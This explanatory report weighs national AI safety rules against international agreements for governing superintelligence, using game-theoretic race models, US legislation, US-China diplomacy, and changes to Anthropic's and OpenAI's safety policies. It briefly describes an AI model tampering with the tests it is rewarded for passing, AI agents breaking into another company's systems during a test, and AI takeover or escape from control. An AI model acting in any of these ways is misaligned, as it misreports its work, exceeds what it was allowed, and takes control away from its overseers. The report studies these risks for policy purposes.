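# National safety standards or global mechanisms: which should come first if superintelligence arrives before coordination?

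## What is the choice between national standards and global mechanisms?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but some of the world's richest companies are trying to, and they may succeed before the major powers have agreed how to control it. Governments that take this prospect seriously have to decide whether to work first on safety rules that one country passes and enforces alone, or on agreements that bind several countries. People with similar fears about the technology disagree about which should come first.

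*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state, while a state which keeps control of a powerful enough system threatens the survival of its rivals. A rule that binds only one country's companies therefore covers only part of the danger. An international agreement could cover more, if governments can reach one in time and rely on it afterwards.

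### The terms of the debate

A single system would be superintelligent if it outperformed the leading physicists, virologists, programmers and military planners, each in their own field. A chess program that beats every human is not superintelligent, since it does only one thing. Lawmakers sometimes define the term differently. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains, and also AI that could destroy humanity. Under that wording, a system could be banned for the damage it might do, even if people still outperformed it at most work.

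A frontier developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI models of its time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one. In November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for both building smarter AI and limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Frontier developers depend on compute, the chips and processing that train and run AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

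Progress could accelerate further through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. For instance, a model might devise a better training method, which its developer would use to train a successor that would find the next improvement sooner.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, a developer might reward a model whenever its software passes a set of tests, and the model might learn to tamper with the tests. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a misaligned system that could overpower humanity poses the risk that MacAskill and Moorhouse call AI takeover.

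A national standard is a safety requirement that one jurisdiction, whether a country, a US state or the European Union, sets and enforces on its own authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that at the start of December 2026 the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Three bills in Congress would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject, but none of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws.

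A global mechanism is an arrangement between countries that sets, checks or enforces limits on AI. Such arrangements range from a treaty with inspectors to a hotline for AI incidents like the one the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

Coordination means mutual commitments on AI development, between at least the United States and China, that each side can rely on. If both governments promised not to let AI systems run AI research without human supervision, and each could check that the other was keeping the promise, they would have coordination on that point. The hotline does not meet this definition. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what either side would have to tell the other.

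### Two meanings of "super intelligence"

The "SI" in "SI Force" stands for "super intelligence", but the government uses the term differently from the industry. On September 29, 2026, the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) that President Trump had signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" at federal agencies. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traces the order's definition to the existing statute on AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, so it includes spam filters.

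The order changed the executive branch's terminology but not the law. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence” and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*, explains that federal statutes still cover the same technologies, although the president's science adviser must now propose a new statutory definition. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near the higher bar. Spelling helps somewhat to distinguish the industry's term, usually written "superintelligence", from the order's "Super Intelligence", but reporters often print Trump's spoken phrase as a single word.

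The double meaning matters most in diplomacy. The White House calls its new talks with Beijing the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which sounds like a negotiation over superintelligence. *Urgent* (2026), a report on the same agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. They concern AI in general, and the White House's name for them is not evidence that the two governments have begun to discuss limits on systems that surpass humans.

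### What "before coordination" can mean

Advisers who worry that superintelligence will arrive before coordination may mean any of three situations, and advice that suits one can be useless in another.

If superintelligence is close and no agreement exists, governments can still take nearly any kind of action, but they have little time. They can pass laws, recruit inspectors, start talks, or even negotiate a halt, which is an agreed stop to the development of more capable AI until stated conditions are met. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, to be the strongest of the three American bills. They say its biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the largest training runs would by then use nine or ten times as much compute as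 on the day the bill became law.

AI may be speeding up research while talks are under way. To show how hard it would be to make decisions at that pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real deliberations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. In another version, technology advances at its historical pace, but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

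Under such conditions, a government mostly has to work with powers it already holds. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, long before the rest of the bill's system was running. Internationally, leaders could still use an existing hotline or exchange a short, simple promise that each side can already check. A new treaty that needs years of drafting and ratification would come too late. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly think that agreements to share power once AI matches human abilities are feasible only if work on them begins before the acceleration.

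The situation in late 2026 is somewhere between these two. The governments are talking, but no agreement between them limits development, and OpenAI's leaders say AI is already accelerating scientific discovery.

The remaining possibility is that one actor already has superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme case a "strategic monopoly", in which one state dominates completely and its rivals' fate depends on its will. They liken its advantage over other nations to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. What others can still do depends on the actor. If it is a company, its own government might inspect it, license it or take over the project, so long as the company still obeys. A state that holds the technology can restrain itself by law or offer to share control, but other countries have little power to compel it, so any agreement depends largely on its consent. If the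 system has escaped its developer's control, neither national law nor a treaty is much use, because the people they bind no longer control the system.

### Why a government has to choose

A government can pursue both approaches, as the Sanders–Casar bill would. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and it would require that department to work with the State Department toward international agreements banning superintelligence. Putting one approach first does not mean rejecting the other. Someone who prioritizes national standards can still support an international hotline, for example. The order matters when the two approaches compete for the same resources or when one has to wait for the other.

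National standards and global mechanisms do compete for limited resources. When Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September 2026, AI was one of several items, alongside trade and military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). To get Beijing to concede on the inspection of data centers, Washington would probably have to concede something on another item. Expert staff are also scarce. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models, and an international inspectorate would need many of the same people. Legislators' time and a president's attention are limited too.

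National standards and global mechanisms conflict outright when a country must decide whether to restrain its own developers before a rival agrees to do the same. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Their objection is strongest in a race, a contest in which each developer or state expects a large loss if another reaches superintelligence first. Trump described AI this way to the United Nations that week, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On this view, a country that restrains itself early weakens its position and gets nothing in return. But a government that waits for its rival to sign an agreement lets that rival block its domestic safety law.

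National policy can also hinder diplomacy. In the same speech, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued before the Security Council against new international governance structures that could constrain innovation. The summit with Xi still produced a dialogue and a hotline, but officials who have opposed international structures in principle will find it harder to propose one with inspectors.

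American politicians and advocates have taken different positions on whether national standards or global mechanisms should come first. Sanders urged Trump to seek limits jointly with Xi, but the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would take effect without waiting for China. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between the two presidents but then declined to endorse the domestic ban, preferring what he called "a more measured approach". Both men want action at home and abroad, but they disagree about how far the United States should go alone.

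The two approaches also overlap, because governments carry out treaties through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member state to make the prohibited activities crimes under its own law, which the United States did in 1998. An AI agreement would also need national laws behind it. If the United States promised China that American companies would slow down, it would need legal authority to slow them. The SAFE AI Act would supply some of that authority. Under the Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability and could require human oversight, which in effect would let it forbid fully automated AI research. Congress might grant this power for purely domestic reasons, and a later president could use it to keep a promise to another country.

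### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over which should come first is about four questions of fact: how hard alignment is, how much time is left, how large the lead is, and whether one country could check that another was keeping an agreement.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. If a careful developer can do this with modest effort, a national standard could set a safety floor, the minimum safety work required before a developer proceeds. The leading country could then by itself remove much of the danger of an accident, though it would still face the question of who controls the result. If alignment is too hard for any developer to manage at the speed of a race, the same floor offers little protection, because developers elsewhere remain free to build something that nobody can control. In that case, the argument for an agreed halt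 becomes much stronger.

Short timelines favor measures a government can take quickly over long statutes and long treaties. The quickest option is often an executive order at home, though two leaders can also agree on a hotline within days. How much a country can do alone without falling behind depends on the lead, meaning how far the front-runner is ahead of the next competitor. Trump says that the United States leads China "by a lot". If the lead is a year, Washington could require six months of extra safety work and American developers would still be ahead. If it is two months, the same rule could let a developer outside American law overtake them.

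Compute becomes important to diplomats when they need verification, a way for each party to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, a scarce physical input that states learned to control, and propose that governments monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that report their location. Governments do not yet have the information these measures would provide. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the alleged diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, and Huang said he had been unaware of it.

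Even if inspectors could count every chip, a fixed limit on training compute would become less effective over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls roughly threefold each year. If a treaty set a ceiling in FLOP and its members never lowered it, then two years later developers could, without breaching the treaty, train a model that would have needed about nine times the permitted compute when the treaty was signed.

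## How does a race change what a national safety rule achieves?

If a country's developers have only a small lead, a strict national minimum safety standard may let a foreign rival overtake them. Formal models help show when that happens and how much a government can still improve safety on its own.

### How the lead limits safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

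A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. When e = 0, the team does not mind who wins safely, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its expected payoff is then just under s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gains by cutting corners whenever

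s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the leader chooses a safety level of s = D/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it chose more safety, the follower would cut its own safety to get ahead. If it chose less, it would still win but run a needless risk. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the case where capabilities are public.

The front-runner can give up some of its lead to be safer, and enmity determines how much safety a given lead allows. With more competitors, the top two teams are likely to be closer together, which leaves the front-runner less lead to give up. If each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

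### What a floor does, in numbers

These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates of any real race. The leader is 0.3 ahead of a foreign follower, and enmity is 1. With no rule, the leader chooses s = 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

Now suppose the leader's government imposes a minimum safety level of 0.8, which does not bind the follower. The follower can win with any safety level below 0.5, so it picks one just under that, and the risk of disaster falls to about 50%. A neutral country would welcome this, but the leader's government would not. Its chance of an outcome it values drops from 30% to zero, because it has lost the race and, at enmity 1, it considers a safe foreign victory no better than a disaster.

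With enmity at 0.5, the same rule makes the world less safe. Without any rule, the leader would have chosen s = 0.6, for a risk of 40%. With the floor in place, the follower's payoff is almost 0.5 from winning and 0.4 from letting the leader win, so it cuts corners and the risk rises to about 50%.

| Rule (leader ahead by 0.3) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 70%, leader wins | 40%, leader wins |
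| Floor of 0.4 on the leader alone | About 90%, follower wins | 40%, leader wins |
| Floor of 0.8 on the leader alone | About 50%, follower wins | About 50%, follower wins |
| Floor of 0.8 on both | At most 20%, leader wins | At most 20%, leader wins |

A floor on both teams works much better. If the leader only meets the floor of 0.8, the risk is 20%. But because the follower can't go below 0.8 either, the leader can use its lead to be completely safe and still win, which brings the risk to zero.

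A safety floor that binds only the leader does the most harm when it is just strict enough to let the follower win. At enmity 1, a floor of 0.31 would let the follower win, but only with a safety level below 0.01, so disaster would be almost certain. A stricter floor would let the follower be more careful and still win. That is a poor argument for making such floors strict, though, since it assumes that the follower knows exactly how careful it can be without losing, and is that careful.

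### A second lab at home

A national safety rule can reduce the risk if the leader's closest competitor is in the same country. Suppose a second domestic lab is only 0.05 behind the leader, the foreign lab is still 0.3 behind, and enmity between all the labs is 1. With no rule, the leader can stay ahead only by limiting its safety level to 0.05, and the risk is 95%. A national minimum of 0.3 stops the two domestic labs from undercutting each other on safety. The foreign lab would have to drop all precautions just to match the leader, so it gains nothing by trying. The leader wins, and the risk falls to 70%.

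One government has cut the risk by 25 percentage points without a treaty and without losing to its foreign rival, but it cannot raise the safety floor much further. At a floor of 0.35, the foreign lab could win with a safety level just under 0.05, which would return the risk to 95%. A national rule can end the domestic race, but the country's lead over foreign developers limits how high the floor can safely go. To raise it beyond that limit, the government needs foreign developers to accept the floor too.

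More recent work suggests that the domestic race creates a lot of danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modeled three labs during a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, racing labs put half their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share of compute for all three, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

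If one lab alone slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut the share of compute they spend on research only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. The risk also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four. These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule still cuts it to about 4%.

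*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result. It identifies a critical number of firms above which every firm keeps racing even though it expects the outcome to be worse than nothing. This supports national regulation, since a government can bind its own companies to a restraint that none of them would choose alone.

The effect of a rule also depends on what it restricts. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each gain in safety means an equal loss of speed, so a minimum safety level also limits speed. In Gan's model, labs choose safety and speed separately. If a rule makes each lab use 25% of its compute for safety, up from 5%, the labs race harder and put all their remaining compute into capability research. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited speed. Gan applies this to the voluntary accord that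 six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

A safety rule can also backfire if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no regulation.

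### How long a leader can wait

The 2013 model uses a fixed lead and does not show how fast a follower catches up once the leader slows down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds this. A follower makes progress through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has already discovered. In the paper's scenario, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower has fewer discoveries left to absorb as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

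This is better news for national rules than a six-month lead would suggest, but 12 months is far less than the 51 months of delay under Gan's common rule. If the common rule may delay the labs by at most 12 months, it cuts the risk from 75% to 47%. (The two 12-month figures come from separate calculations. A leader that slows down without halting keeps feeding discoveries to its follower, so a year's delay would not necessarily leave it in front.)

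When the follower keeps racing, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world as a whole. A regulator who looked only at domestic developers would therefore think the rule had worked. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when AI systems are most capable, which gives the follower a chance to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

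### Luck, information and desperate followers

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, measures how reliably a better score leads to victory. As m grows without limit, the model gives the same D/e result as the 2013 model. With m = 5, a leader whose score a safety rule had put 0.1 behind would still win 38% of the time, while in the 2013 model it would never win.

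Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because cutting corners then more reliably helps a competitor win. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials understood much better what a bomb required, and the United States pursued one in secret and at great expense.

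A country therefore loses least by restraining itself early, while nobody knows which approach will work. AI may already be past that stage. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and developers now improve their models largely by adding compute and data to existing methods.

Many safety rules make developers disclose what their systems can do, and foreign rivals can read the disclosures. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. A follower that learns it is far behind may give up, but teams that learn they are level will cut corners. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead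 in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own, reaching 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had four.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the 2013 race model is static, so it leaves out monitoring, coordination and how teams react to each other over time. In the 2026 model, when the danger is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe each other well, each may keep racing in the hope that the other will stop first.

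Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose their pace while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms always race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome. In between, either racing or restraint can be stable, but restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A disclosure rule may therefore help in a long contest where each firm can respond to the other's restraint by holding back too, but do harm in a one-off sprint. AI development so far seems closer to the long contest, though the last few months before superintelligence may not be.

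*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also models the race over time. Each state can deploy a risky technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that is behind and has little chance of winning waits. A hostile state that is somewhat closer takes the risk of deploying now, because cutting corners on safety is its only way to win. If it then catches up, it may become more careful, since it can get the same performance more safely.

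A larger lead is not always safer. A national rule that slows the leader could tempt a follower that had given up back into the race, or it could calm a desperate follower by letting it catch up. The outcome depends on how hostile and how capable the follower is, and a regulator may know little about either.

Safety improvements can also increase the overall risk. In one numerical example from Stafford and colleagues, with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back from their most powerful technology if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, both use it at once. Research that cut the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall risk. Larger improvements do reduce it, and at high enmity even small ones are more likely to help, because the states would take the risk anyway.

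### Could speed be safer?

In most of these models, the danger comes from haste. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on whether that is right. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

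Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Inspectors can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. A government that cannot tell a rival's capabilities or intentions assumes the worst and may act before it falls behind. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. Faster development would shorten this period, provided each side could see roughly how far the other had got. AGI might then help governments predict how rivals would interpret a sanction or a blockade, and so avoid escalation by mistake.

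Brundage sees the pace itself as the problem. Companies and countries cut corners because AI is hard to make safe and secure and being first has benefits. He warns that automated weapons might escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, or that a state might attack because it believes a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Terrorists could use a capable model to make a biological weapon, and developers could lose control of a system altogether. He proposes baseline safety standards that countries adopt and verify globally, with rewards for compliance and penalties for cheating.

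If Kreps is right, a national rule that only slows the leader prolongs the dangerous period, while one that requires developers to publish test results or the scale of their training shortens the period of uncertainty. If Brundage is right, a slower pace is valuable in itself, but no country can achieve it alone. Both see value in giving rivals more information.

Brundage has the stronger case on speed. Kreps's argument depends on a race that is both fast and transparent, and the volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. Kreps partly agrees, conceding that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. The argument also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so that acceleration could remove many years of suspicion. If AGI is close, the period of suspicion is already short, and hurrying would shorten that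 period only slightly while leaving less time for testing.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The most pessimistic results above assume that one country wins and that its safety level alone determines the outcome. If several countries will build superintelligence anyway, a national rule makes the domestic systems safer, even if a foreign system arrives first. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states then choose less safety, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. In their simplest case, with enmity at 1, safety falls by half when the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's.

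Companies may also see advantages in deploying second. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), firms sometimes delay deployment to learn from a rival's experiments, although a strong first-mover advantage still produces a race to the bottom. The paper is about ordinary markets, but a developer that expects the first superintelligence to decide the competition permanently would have little reason to wait.

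A second assumption is that safety only slows a developer down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the belief that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. It argues that dismantling oversight lets dangerous capabilities spread unchecked and removes the tools for keeping powerful AI under human control. If some precautions also make a system more reliable, that offsets part of the performance lost to safety. In the 2013 model, halving this loss has the same effect as doubling the lead. In the two-team example with enmity at 1, the leader could then maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall from 70% to 40%. A government can pay for research to reduce the loss without waiting for anyone's agreement, but it might not get the full benefit. In Gan's model, labs race faster when safety research becomes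 more productive, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

Politicians can raise or lower enmity more directly than they can change the other assumptions. A Lawfare article quotes Vice President Vance's warning that if America pauses AI development, people could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the military to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

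In the two-team example, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the floor that the leader can bear alone from 0.3 to 0.6. Diplomacy can therefore make a national rule more effective well before it produces a treaty. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging rival projects. It is hard to say how much these steps would raise the floor in practice, because nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing, and speeches for domestic voters may exaggerate it.

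## Has competition weakened safety rules in practice?

There is clearer evidence that competition has weakened AI companies' promises about the future than that it has weakened the safeguards they already use. Governments have also relaxed rules, citing competitiveness, but domestic politics and compliance costs explain those decisions at least as well.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first AI company to publish such a framework for catastrophic risks, and 11 others have since followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy set levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each to a set of safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause a model's development and deployment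 if the model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The formal race models rest on much the same reasoning. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen". It changed its rule because it expected the situation to arise, before any careless rival had forced it to choose.

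Anthropic has given several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) puts more weight on other problems. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic could not persuade other companies or governments to act on such ambiguous evidence, and Washington had in any case turned toward growth and competitiveness. A single company may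 also be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. The research organization RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required. Williams and Freund explain that the old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

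Competition still explains the change best. A company without rivals could have waited for better tests and security, giving up some revenue. The lack of regulation is hardly a separate explanation, since a rule binding every leading developer would have removed much of the competitive pressure. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic sincerely believed the world was safer with it at the frontier or mainly wanted to protect its income, since either motive would have led to this change. Critics who replied to Karnofsky pointed to the fortunes that Anthropic's leaders stood to make when it went public.

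The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to any case where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a real pause unlikely. According to them, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, but now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place, but protection against theft of its models by state-level attackers is now only a recommendation to the whole industry.

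Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the race models predict the most danger. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which leaves the decision to its own judgment.

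### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025).

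The argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous capability achieves little once someone else has released it. That can be true for each company individually. But if every developer had the same clause, a single careless release could let all the others reduce their safeguards to just above the careless developer's level, and each could argue that it had added little to the danger. OpenAI's conditions limit this, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

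The clause plainly exists because of competition, but it only permits a reduction. OpenAI did not invoke it in its August and September 2026 statements about Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework.

### OpenAI slows down

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI accepted delays that would be unexpected in a pure race to the bottom. AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the breach. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

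Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to deploy. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. New monitoring systems used about 20% as much computing power as it took to run the models they monitored. The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also reports delays to parts of Astra's development and release.

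OpenAI made these sacrifices without first asking its competitors to do the same. Its own framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so a voluntary rule seems to have affected what the company did. This is consistent with the race models, in which a leader can give up part of its lead for safety, and a few weeks is not much. The breach had also given OpenAI a reason to be careful whatever its rivals were doing, because another break-in would have harmed its reputation and invited regulation. We therefore cannot tell from this episode how OpenAI would respond if safety required a six-month delay.

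OpenAI's experience shows how quickly the technology can overtake a company's rules. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level. Outside scrutiny has increased since then. In November, OpenAI began what it calls embedded assessments, in which four organizations, including the AI testing group METR, independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

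### Washington against the states

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he said the United States was racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI, and argued that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states concerned. He also asked for a draft federal law to preempt them.

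An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law, later the same month.

Competition with China was the stated reason for the order, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Companies would complain about having to follow fifty different laws even if China had no AI industry. Trump also objected that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers, which has little to do with China. And in 2026, while the race continued, the same administration became stricter. It developed a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release, which could give officials access for up to 30 days (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*), and its SI Force later told frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Models had meanwhile become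 more capable and had caused embarrassing incidents. Domestic politics therefore explains the order better than foreign competition does. Some officials may sincerely have believed that state laws would make America lose the race, but officials who simply wanted less regulation would have supported the same order.

### Why OpenAI now supports state laws

OpenAI has become more supportive of regulation. In September 2026, its global affairs chief endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had not previously backed (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He also called for mandatory national safety requirements and said that OpenAI had slowed or stopped development before when it could not make a system safe enough, and would do so again.

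OpenAI's endorsements were a smaller concession than they might seem. All four bills had already passed the legislature, and only one, on chatbots and children, would place many direct duties on a company like OpenAI. Of the other three, one regulates companies that make synthetic DNA, and two set rules for the organizations that assess or audit AI.

Support for regulation is also consistent with the race models. A developer that wants to be more careful but fears being overtaken gains from a rule that also binds its rivals. So does a developer that wants to burden smaller competitors, and Axios notes that critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of this motive. Lehane answers that the requirements should cover only the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier. If Congress followed this advice, the rules would do little to keep small companies out, but they would still keep OpenAI from being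 the only careful developer.

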